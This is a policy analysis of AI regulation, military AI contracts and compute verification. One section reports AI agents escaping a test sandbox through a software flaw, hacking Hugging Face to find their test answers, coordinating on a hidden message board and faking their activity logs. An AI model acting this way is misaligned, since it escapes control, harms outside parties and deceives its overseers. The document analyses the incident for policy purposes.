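China's main rules on generative AI date from August 2023 and cover services for the public in mainland China. Providers must keep out illegal content, including anything that undermines the state's authority, and use lawful training data. Before launching a service that could sway public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. This is stricter than in Europe or the American states, which don't require official approval before a release. But Chinese officials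 mostly check for political and social harms. A framework that government-backed experts published in September 2025 covers loss of control and dangerous weapons, but companies don't have to follow it.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI do not apply to organisations that develop or use it without offering it to the public, so they exclude the armed forces and any model that a company keeps for its own use. China's cybersecurity and data laws leave the regulation of military networks and data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and publishes few of its rules.

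### One model from training to a defence ministry

Suppose an American company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It sells the model to the public in Europe and California, then to a defence ministry, and finally builds a separate version for military use only. Its duties would change at each stage:

| Stage | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Notify the Commission | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
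| Internal testing and use | Few firm duties before release, though the voluntary code asks for risk assessment | Send confidential risk summaries and report incidents |
| Civilian release | Carry out all the systemic-risk duties | Publish a report on the model and its risks |
| Sale of the same model to a ministry | Duties for the model continue, but the ministry's purely military system is exempt | Duties continue, but risks from lawful federal activity don't count |
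| Military-only version | Exempt | Publish a report, with secrets removed, unless a federal contract conflicts with this |

AI companies already routinely sell to defence ministries. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Military buyers benefit to some extent from companies' duties under civilian law, because a company that fixes a dangerous fault in its public product will usually fix it for all customers. But civilian tests mainly check whether a stranger could misuse the model or whether it might escape control. They don't measure whether an intelligence officer can trust it to tell a school bus from a missile launcher.

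California's exemption is narrower than Europe's in one way, because it covers only the American government. A catastrophic risk from the British defence ministry's use of a model would still count. But the definition of catastrophic risk would not cover most warfare. It includes unsupervised conduct that would be murder if a person did it, and killing enemy soldiers in battle is generally not murder.

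The military-only version is the weakest point in both systems. Its developer may have removed safeguards at the customer's request, since an army planning cyberattacks doesn't want a model that refuses to help. European regulators could not ask to see the military version. Californian officials could, at most, read a report from which the company had deleted anything sensitive to national security.

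### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents was the first serious test of the state laws. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet. The agents found an unknown flaw in a service that fetched software for them and moved through OpenAI's network to a machine with internet access, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to their test, using stolen credentials among other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

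OpenAI may not have had to report any of this. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the three state laws define a reportable incident in the same way. Three of the four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the risk condition would be the hardest to meet. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena found this less clear, because the test was meant to elicit hacking inside the sandbox, not an attack on a real company.

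On 10 August a Californian official told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Later that month METR, a research group that tests AI models, published an investigation that found about 1,200 agents had used a secret message board, about 700 had joined the attack, and some had faked parts of their activity logs. The faked logs make deception much easier to show than it was when the official spoke, but they do not establish whether the risk of a catastrophe had risen.

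Even a mandatory report would have revealed little, because SB 53 requires only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The public learned more from OpenAI's disclosures and from METR, but OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. METR could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. METR also agreed not to assess whether the company's safeguards and response had been adequate.

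Europe's rules are somewhat better suited to such a case. Under the voluntary code, companies should report a serious cyberattack involving their model within five days. But the Commission could not impose fines until August, and the stronger of the two models was not on the market.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once fought (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by requiring reports within 72 hours, and three of its four triggers for a report would not depend on harm (LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*). Broader triggers would produce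 some useless reports, but OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and a state agency could read that many reports.

### What a lawsuit can do

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under older laws. He claims unfair competition, partly because OpenAI allegedly misled people about how safely it tested its models, and public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the hack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth before safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory had found. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

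The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents against the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000, but it could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement that reached a customer. Californian courts counted violations in a similar way when they imposed $302 million on Johnson & Johnson over its pelvic implants. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order it to change its practices. Such an order could matter more than the money because it could set testing rules that SB 53 lacks.

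Liability works best when an accident is large enough to hurt the company but small enough for it to pay for the damage. A company worth $500 billion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most 5% of it, and nobody could sue after an extinction, so the threat of lawsuits gives companies too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. Suits over small escapes can still help if they make companies fix the faults that could later cause a large one. But they could also make companies less willing to disclose escapes, which is a good reason to make reporting compulsory.

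### The White House Accord and Amodei's plan

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, partly to prevent unintended hacking. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check the controls, and an independent board committee would oversee the process, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported. The leaders of Microsoft and the defence software company Palantir attended but did not sign.

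On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies would set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has agreed what they should measure. The accord improves on much existing law by covering training as well as release, but a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

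Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants binding rules but opposes a general pause. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, to give people time to find the model's faults before it passes them on.

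Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping regulation to serve itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, and a compulsory wait would slow a rival catching up. But the wait would apply to Anthropic too, and legislators could exempt smaller companies, as the state laws exempt them from their main duties. Whether the plan serves the public depends largely on who appoints the evaluators and whether the government can act on their findings.

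### Whether regulation moves development elsewhere

These laws apply wherever a company's customers are, which makes it difficult for companies to escape strict rules by moving abroad, as they often warn they will. The EU Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including foreign providers, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring found that the state laws cover any frontier developer whose models are available in those states. A company that moved its laboratory from San Francisco to Singapore would keep the same duties unless it also gave up its Californian customers. Companies have sometimes withheld products from Europe, as Meta did with some models in 2024, but Meta did not move the development of those models as a result.

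Complying with the present laws also costs too little to justify relocating a company, since a safety framework and an audit are cheap compared with training a frontier model. For the same reason, the laws hardly alter the incentives in the race between two states. A company can obey all of them and still train the most dangerous model it can build, as long as it describes its precautions honestly and follows them.

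Amodei's wait would slow a company more. Suppose a company needs six months to build each much stronger model and makes no progress while it waits. Each step would then take eight or nine months, and a rival that was a year behind and never waited would catch up in three or four years. The real delay would be shorter because staff could keep working with older models. The United States could therefore adopt such a rule alone for a while if its lead is as long as Trump says. It could not keep the rule indefinitely unless China adopted a similar one, and American law does not reach Chinese developers that sell nothing in the United States.

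National law can still protect people in other countries. OpenAI's agents also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, according to the complaint described by IBTimes UK, so better monitoring in San Francisco would have protected Australians. National law could also help prevent the misread cyberattack described earlier, in which China needed an explanation within hours. California's 15-day deadline is far too long for that, and so is 72 hours. SB 53 has a 24-hour rule, but only for incidents that threaten imminent death or serious injury.

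Civilian AI laws have the least influence over the systems most likely to frighten a rival government. A model that a company uses only internally has no customers through whom a foreign regulator could reach it, and a version built only for an army is exempt. The main limits on the military version are the army's own policies, the law of war and any terms the company can get into its contract.

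## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for every lawful purpose. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, then declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Two federal courts reached opposite results on that decision, and neither settled who should decide how armed forces use a privately built model.

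### Two limits in a contract

American defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public, and allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly the use of weapons that fire without human involvement. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model or enforce the limits technically, so it had to rely on the Pentagon to follow them.

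Anthropic opposed using Claude for autonomous warfare because it thought the model was too unreliable, an objection that could disappear as models improve. It opposed mass surveillance because AI makes things possible that existing law did not anticipate. American agencies can buy some location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant. If an analyst needed an hour to turn one person's records into a profile, profiling a million people would keep 500 analysts busy for a year. If a model could do it for ten cents a person, the whole job would cost $100,000 under the same laws.

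In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", and on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording for all the department's AI contracts. Officials did not want to depend on a company's permission. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic expected officials to call the company in real time whenever they needed an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says media reports linked that use to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it.

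Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The first action would imply that Claude was dangerous, and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing some of them six months to switch. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

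### Two laws and two courts

In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. The older one, section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. Congress gave challenges under the 2018 Act to the federal appeals court in Washington, the DC Circuit, while challenges under section 3252 start in an ordinary trial court. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in Washington and one in San Francisco. The rulings left the government's four measures in different positions:

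| Measure | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No federal agency may use Claude | Trump's order | Blocked in San Francisco |
| Military contractors may not deal with Anthropic at all | None, as the government conceded | Blocked in San Francisco |
| No Claude in national security systems | Section 3252 | Struck down in San Francisco |
| No Claude in the Pentagon's supply chain | 2018 Act | Upheld in Washington |

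Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the first three measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She held that section 3252 is about covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. In a four-page risk memo, the Pentagon had warned that the company might disable Claude during an operation. But neither side disputed that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

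Lin concluded that the real motive was to punish Anthropic for criticising the government, which violates the constitutional right to free speech. In the memo, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He wrote it three days after Hegseth had announced the decision, and two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

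The DC Circuit had refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. It gave more weight to the Pentagon's need to manage its AI during a war than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that manipulation does not require bad intentions, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic may have no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot use the same version forever. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users.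 The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* quotes the majority's worry about models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering only deceptive, subversive acts, because it lists manipulation alongside sabotage and malicious tampering. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

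The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference between the rulings. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. But the courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's campaigning for AI regulation. This is plausible, since Anthropic had campaigned for years without being penalised. Lin was also judging the announcements by Trump and Hegseth, which attacked the company's politics at length.

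The government's best argument for a designation is that contractors build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon, and ending Anthropic's own contract would not remove Claude from those products. Lin replied that this problem did not appear in the memo and that ordinary purchasing rules seemed able to deal with it. The argument that Claude is unpredictable is weaker, because it applies equally to the models the Pentagon bought instead. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

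### After the September ruling

Anthropic asked the full DC Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

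In the meantime, the exclusion applies only where a Pentagon official writes it into a contract. The contractor then may not use Claude for that work but may still use it elsewhere in its business, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. But the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, a month after the designation. By 1 December, vetted cybersecurity teams across the American public sector could use a newer version, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). This makes it harder to believe that officials generally see the company as a saboteur, though finding software flaws is a different job from running a military operation.

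The courts ruled on how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its demands. They did not decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, whether the surveillance Anthropic feared would be legal, or whether Hegseth could have used the Defense Production Act to compel the company. Lin protected what Anthropic said about its limits on Claude's use but left open whether the limits themselves are protected speech, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* points out.

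### The rules that bind the military

Under an "any lawful use" contract, the limits are the law and the Pentagon's own policies. The main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard is looser than meaningful human control and does not require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them, and the weapons must pass realistic tests. The directive exempts some systems from the senior review, including supervised defences that protect ships and bases from sudden attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

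The directive is an internal order whose requirements Congress has not made law, so a defence secretary can rewrite it. Congress does require the Pentagon to report any change within 30 days and to report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

Military lawyers must also review every new weapon before the Pentagon buys it. They ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. The lawyers work for the department that wants the weapon and seldom publish their conclusions. Software that only recommends targets may be exempt from both procedures, and it also falls outside the definition agreed in Geneva.

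Congress can hold hearings, demand documents and withhold money. But a recent executive order requires contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks them for information, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. A company that wants more contracts may hesitate to answer frankly. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that a Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report incidents. This would give legislators a source of information other than the Pentagon.

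### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's July statement of principles lists three forbidden uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As written, these limits go further than the terms over which Anthropic lost its contract.

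The contract language that OpenAI published in February was weaker. It allowed all lawful purposes and barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI said the contract held the Pentagon to the rules in place at the time, so a later change in policy would not loosen it. But the directive already permits some weapons that fire without human approval. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo, though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. Without the full contract, outsiders cannot tell whether the July principles or the February wording would prevail in a dispute.

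Elon Musk's xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard in February. In April the news site The Information reported that Google's contract for classified work said its AI should not be used for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract reportedly gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. The Pentagon was therefore willing to put limits much like Anthropic's in a contract, as long as the supplier could not enforce its own reading of them.

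### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines battlefield information and helps officers identify targets. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017. NATO's military command also uses it, and Poland signed a five-year deal for it on 27 November 2026, at an estimated cost of $300 million.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. The New York Times reported in March that the building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base and that the military had used old target data. Newsweek cites American officials who blamed outdated intelligence, ignored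 warnings and overreliance on AI.

AI's role in the strike is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but Amodei said in June he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported. The military has confirmed that it used AI in the war and says people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. The public therefore does not know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, what the approving officer saw, or how much time that officer had to check it.

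An outdated database can cause such an error without AI, and armies bombed the wrong buildings long before Maven. But AI can make the error more frequent by raising the number of strikes. Suppose 1% of target files are out of date and reviewers catch four out of five of those. An army that strikes 200 targets a day would hit the wrong place about once every two and a half days. At 1,000 targets a day, it would do so about twice a day even if reviewers remained equally careful, though they would probably have less time for each file.

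The strike was the worst known error in a campaign that relied on military AI. If an officer approved the strike, Anthropic's limits would not have prevented it, because Claude would have been helping a person choose targets, not waging autonomous war. The Pentagon's directive would not have applied to the recommendation either, so the error fell outside the rules that the two sides spent months arguing about.

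### Who should set the limits

The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in Washington, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to fight. A supplier's conditions can endanger an operation even if the supplier means no harm. An army that buys from eight companies might also have to follow eight sets of rules, written by people voters cannot remove. This is a strong argument against giving a company a say in individual operations, but a weaker one against limits agreed in advance, since the Pentagon can read them before it signs and buy elsewhere. Accountability also depends on voters knowing what happened, and they still did not know what had happened at Minab nine months later.

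Companies can defend their limits by arguing that they know how their models fail. If an engine maker says its engine is unsafe above a certain altitude, an air force would be foolish to ignore the warning. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was partly such a warning, but its limit on surveillance was more of a political judgement, about which its engineers have no special knowledge. Compliance with either limit is hard to check, as Amodei's ignorance about Minab shows, and the customer can switch to a less demanding supplier. A company can also change its mind, as Anthropic did when, on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, it dropped its pledge to pause.

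Legislation would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought. In the article that Homeland Security Newswire republished, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, argues that Americans' privacy should not depend on negotiations between a company and the military. OpenAI also says it supports laws on the riskiest military uses. But Congress has known for years about the purchase of private data and has not banned it, and it would have to write rules for secret systems that change faster than it passes laws. It might also give the Pentagon waivers as broad as those in the directive.

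Legislation is still the best of the three for domestic surveillance. Courts can enforce a warrant requirement, and spying less on its own citizens would do little to weaken the United States against China. Autonomous weapons are harder to legislate on, because a law that slowed American air defences while rivals automated theirs could lead to deaths. Congress could start by turning the directive's testing and review requirements into law and extending them to targeting software. It could also require the Pentagon to publish its findings whenever a strike that used such software kills many civilians.

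## Inspecting AI development on the model of the nuclear agency

Congress can make rules for the Pentagon, but American law gives China no way to check that the Pentagon obeys them. Agreements on dangerous technologies therefore often include verification, a way for one party to check that another is keeping its word. The best-known example is the inspection of nuclear plants. Several researchers have proposed similar inspections for the data centres where companies and governments train frontier models.

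### How nuclear inspection works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires most countries to accept these checks. It allowed the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China to keep their nuclear weapons, but they promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any, and gained access to civilian technology in return. Members may not export nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA can inspect it there. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

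The IAEA calls its checks safeguards. A country first declares its nuclear material and where it is kept, and inspectors then check the accounts against what they can count, weigh and sample. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 50, it should have 90 left. If inspectors find only 81, the missing 9 kilograms exceed the 8 that the agency treats as enough for a bomb, and the country has to explain the difference. Between visits, cameras record the stores and seals show whether anyone has opened a container.

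Inspectors cannot find undeclared nuclear material just by checking a country's accounts. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they regularly visited. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and swab surfaces to test for traces of uranium. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them.

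South Africa was one of the agency's clearest successes. The country had secretly built six nuclear bombs, but it took them apart and joined the treaty in 1991. Inspectors worked through years of operating records from its enrichment plant, compared them with the remaining uranium and found no sign that any weapons material was missing. The government gave them unusual help because it wanted the world to believe its account.

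Inspections are currently failing in Iran, which has kept inspectors out of its damaged nuclear sites since Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency does not know what happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. That month the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The sites were still closed to inspectors on 19 November, when the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Inspectors had measured the stockpile closely before the strikes, but nobody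 could make Iran keep letting them in. The bombing also gives other governments a reason to hesitate before declaring their most valuable sites.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, created its own inspectorate, which visits private chemical plants as well as military depots. Its inspectors confirmed that by 2023 members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, though none has ever done so. Inspection did not stop Syria, which joined in 2013, from hiding part of its programme and using chemical weapons again.

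The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then expanded a secret weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Diplomats later negotiated for years over adding inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

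Inspections explain only part of the difference. A laboratory can make vaccines one month and weapons the next with the same equipment, whereas a stockpile of nerve gas is hard to mistake for anything else. An AI data centre is as large and visible as a chemical plant, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and nobody can tell which by looking at them.

### Two proposals for AI

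Belfield's (2024) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* copies the nuclear system most directly. It proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards for frontier models, monitor whether developers met them and help other countries share the benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement would forbid its members to export large numbers of advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Compliance would thus give countries access to chips, as it gives them access to nuclear technology under the nuclear system.

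Belfield expects both institutions to grow slowly, as the IAEA did; its standard inspection agreement dates only from the early 1970s. National testing institutes would first compare their methods and turn the best into common standards. Remote monitoring would come next, and trial inspections of data centres last. For chips, the first step would be a register based on reports from as few as six companies, including Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Random audits would then check the register, and members would withhold chips only at the end.

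In some ways, chips are better suited to this kind of control than uranium. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the items that nuclear suppliers control, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. The most advanced AI chips are about one in 400,000 of all chips, so the rules would not affect phones or cars.

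The plan's main weakness is its likely membership. Belfield thinks the agency would probably start with American allies and without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger over American export controls and American fears of espionage. Such an agency could stop a third country from attracting developers with lax rules, but it would do little about the race between the two leading powers. Access to chips is also a weak incentive for them to join. The United States does not need permission to buy chips that its own companies design, and China would gain only if the United States agreed to sell it chips that are now withheld.

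A second proposal starts with both powers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty with a threshold of training compute. Government safety institutes would test each model above the threshold during training. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing each one used. Developers could continue unless the institutes found an unacceptable risk, in which case governments would have to make them pause.

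The institutes would also choose the threshold. The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review put it between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, below the 10²⁶ in American state laws. Interpreting the tests would be harder. A model that can't answer hard questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. The institutes would often have to decide on ambiguous results, and each government would have to enforce unwelcome decisions against its own companies while watching whether its rival did the same.

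### The size of a forbidden training run

A threshold in operations translates into a number of chips. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of the H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022. It would perform about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would then take 2.9 million chip-days, or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. With cooling, those chips would draw some 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. Someone trying to evade detection could instead use 7,900 chips for a year, or divide the work among several smaller buildings.

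Inspectors could account for computing in chip-days, as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material in kilograms. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips has 10 million chip-days in every 100 days, and a secret run of 10²⁶ operations would use 29% of them. Even rough records would be enough to reveal a gap that large. A country with 5 million such chips has 500 million chip-days in the same period, and the same run would use only 0.6%. The more computing a country has, the more accurate its accounts must be. The IAEA has the same problem with very large plants. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a 1% measurement error, enough for ten bombs could go missing without showing up in the accounts.

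### Ways of checking

A cheating government could lie about what its declared chips are doing, fail to report some of their work, or build a secret data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states could eventually catch all three with six largely independent layers of checks: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people could be ready first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 technical and administrative methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

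| Method | What it could show | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and location tracking | Who owns each chip and roughly where it is | Partly available, but no international register exists |
| Inspection of data centres | Whether declared chips are present | Usable as soon as governments grant access |
| Satellite images and electricity use | Where large undeclared sites may be | Usable now, but imprecise |
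| Checks on declared workloads | Whether chips did what their owner says | Works with cooperative owners, otherwise research |
| Mechanisms on or beside the chip | How much computing a chip did, and for what | Research, though current chips contain some of the parts |
| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites and false records | Usable now, with uncertain results |

#### Registers and inspections

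A chip's response time can help to show where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures the delay. A chip that answers within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. A late answer proves less, since the network may be slow. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could cover the world for under $1 million over several years. The method depends on a secret key inside each chip, and a government that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

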